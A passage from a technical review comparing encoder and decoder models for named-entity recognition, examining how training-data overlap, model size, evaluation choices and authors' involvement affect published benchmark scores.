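| NuNER | 0.89 | 55.1 |
| PileNER | 0.89 | 56.8 |
| AskNews, after NuNER | 0.90 | 58.5 |

Changing the training data moved the score by 30 points with the same architecture, while the large GLiNER beat UniversalNER by five. Label familiarity doesn't fully explain the 30-point difference, because the datasets also differ in annotation quality and density. For individual labels, familiarity correlated only moderately with F1 (0.30 to 0.52).

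GLiNER and UniversalNER both used PileNER, so the overlap gives neither an advantage over the other. But it makes their comparison with GoLLIE unfair and raises doubts about how well either would handle a really new label.

BUSTER, the financial dataset described earlier, gives some idea of that, with labels such as "buying company" and "selling company". The large GLiNER scored 26.6 on it, eight points below UniversalNER, which it had beaten on the seven test sets. GNER's T5 version, which had led on those sets, scored 27.9. SLIMER, the decoder built for unfamiliar labels, did best.

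Decoders may therefore handle new labels better, but BUSTER is a single dataset and its documents are long. Zamai and colleagues gave most of the models 900 words at a time and GNER only 150. The GLiNER2 paper lists a limit of 512 tokens for the original GLiNER, so if GLiNER was given 900 words at a time, the input would have exceeded its limit.

### Size, scoring and the choice of opponents

The decoders in these tests are usually much larger than the encoders. Mistral-7B has about 20 times as many parameters as BiomedBERT, so its two-point lead on some biomedical datasets doesn't show that writing an answer works better than scoring the input. When Kukić and colleagues compared Qwen3 and RoBERTa taggers of similar size, the two performed about equally well. For someone choosing between available models, the size difference matters more because it adds to the cost of running the model than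 because it makes the comparison unfair.

Small differences between published scores are unreliable too. Li and colleagues list 92.8 for BERT on CoNLL-2003, and Zhan and colleagues list 91.7 for a BERT tagger. That 1.1-point gap is larger than LLaMA's lead over BERT-MRC. LLaMA's 93.85 was also the highest score among eight decoders that each ran once, and the average with the same output format was 93.59.

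Many of the tests come from teams that built one of the models, including the tests of GLiNER, GLiNER2, GLiNER-BioMed, GLiNER-Relex and SLIMER. These teams know how to get the best results from their own model and have less reason to refine the prompt for a rival. One of the eight datasets in the GLiNER-BioMed test also comes from Knowledgator, the company where one of the paper's authors works. Obeidat and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues compared models that others had built, and their results are closer and more mixed. However, Obeidat and colleagues were able to try more training settings for the encoders than for the decoders, so the decoders may have scored higher with more tuning.

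Exact-match scoring can favour either encoders or decoders. It lowers the score of a prompted model that doesn't know a dataset's conventions, as with ChatGPT in 2023, but on Reddit-Impacts the fine-tuned decoders' lead was eight times larger under exact matching than under relaxed scoring. A user who has to redact the exact words would notice the difference between those models, but one who only needs to find the posts that mention a health problem would hardly notice it.

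These comparisons don't include the strongest decoders of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5-mini is the small version of a model that OpenAI has since replaced. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on difficult business documents in *ExtractBench Pro*, but *ExtractBench Pro* tested coding agents and did not test encoders. To compare these newer models with GLiNER, researchers would have to test them all on the same texts and unfamiliar labels, using a carefully developed prompt for the decoders.
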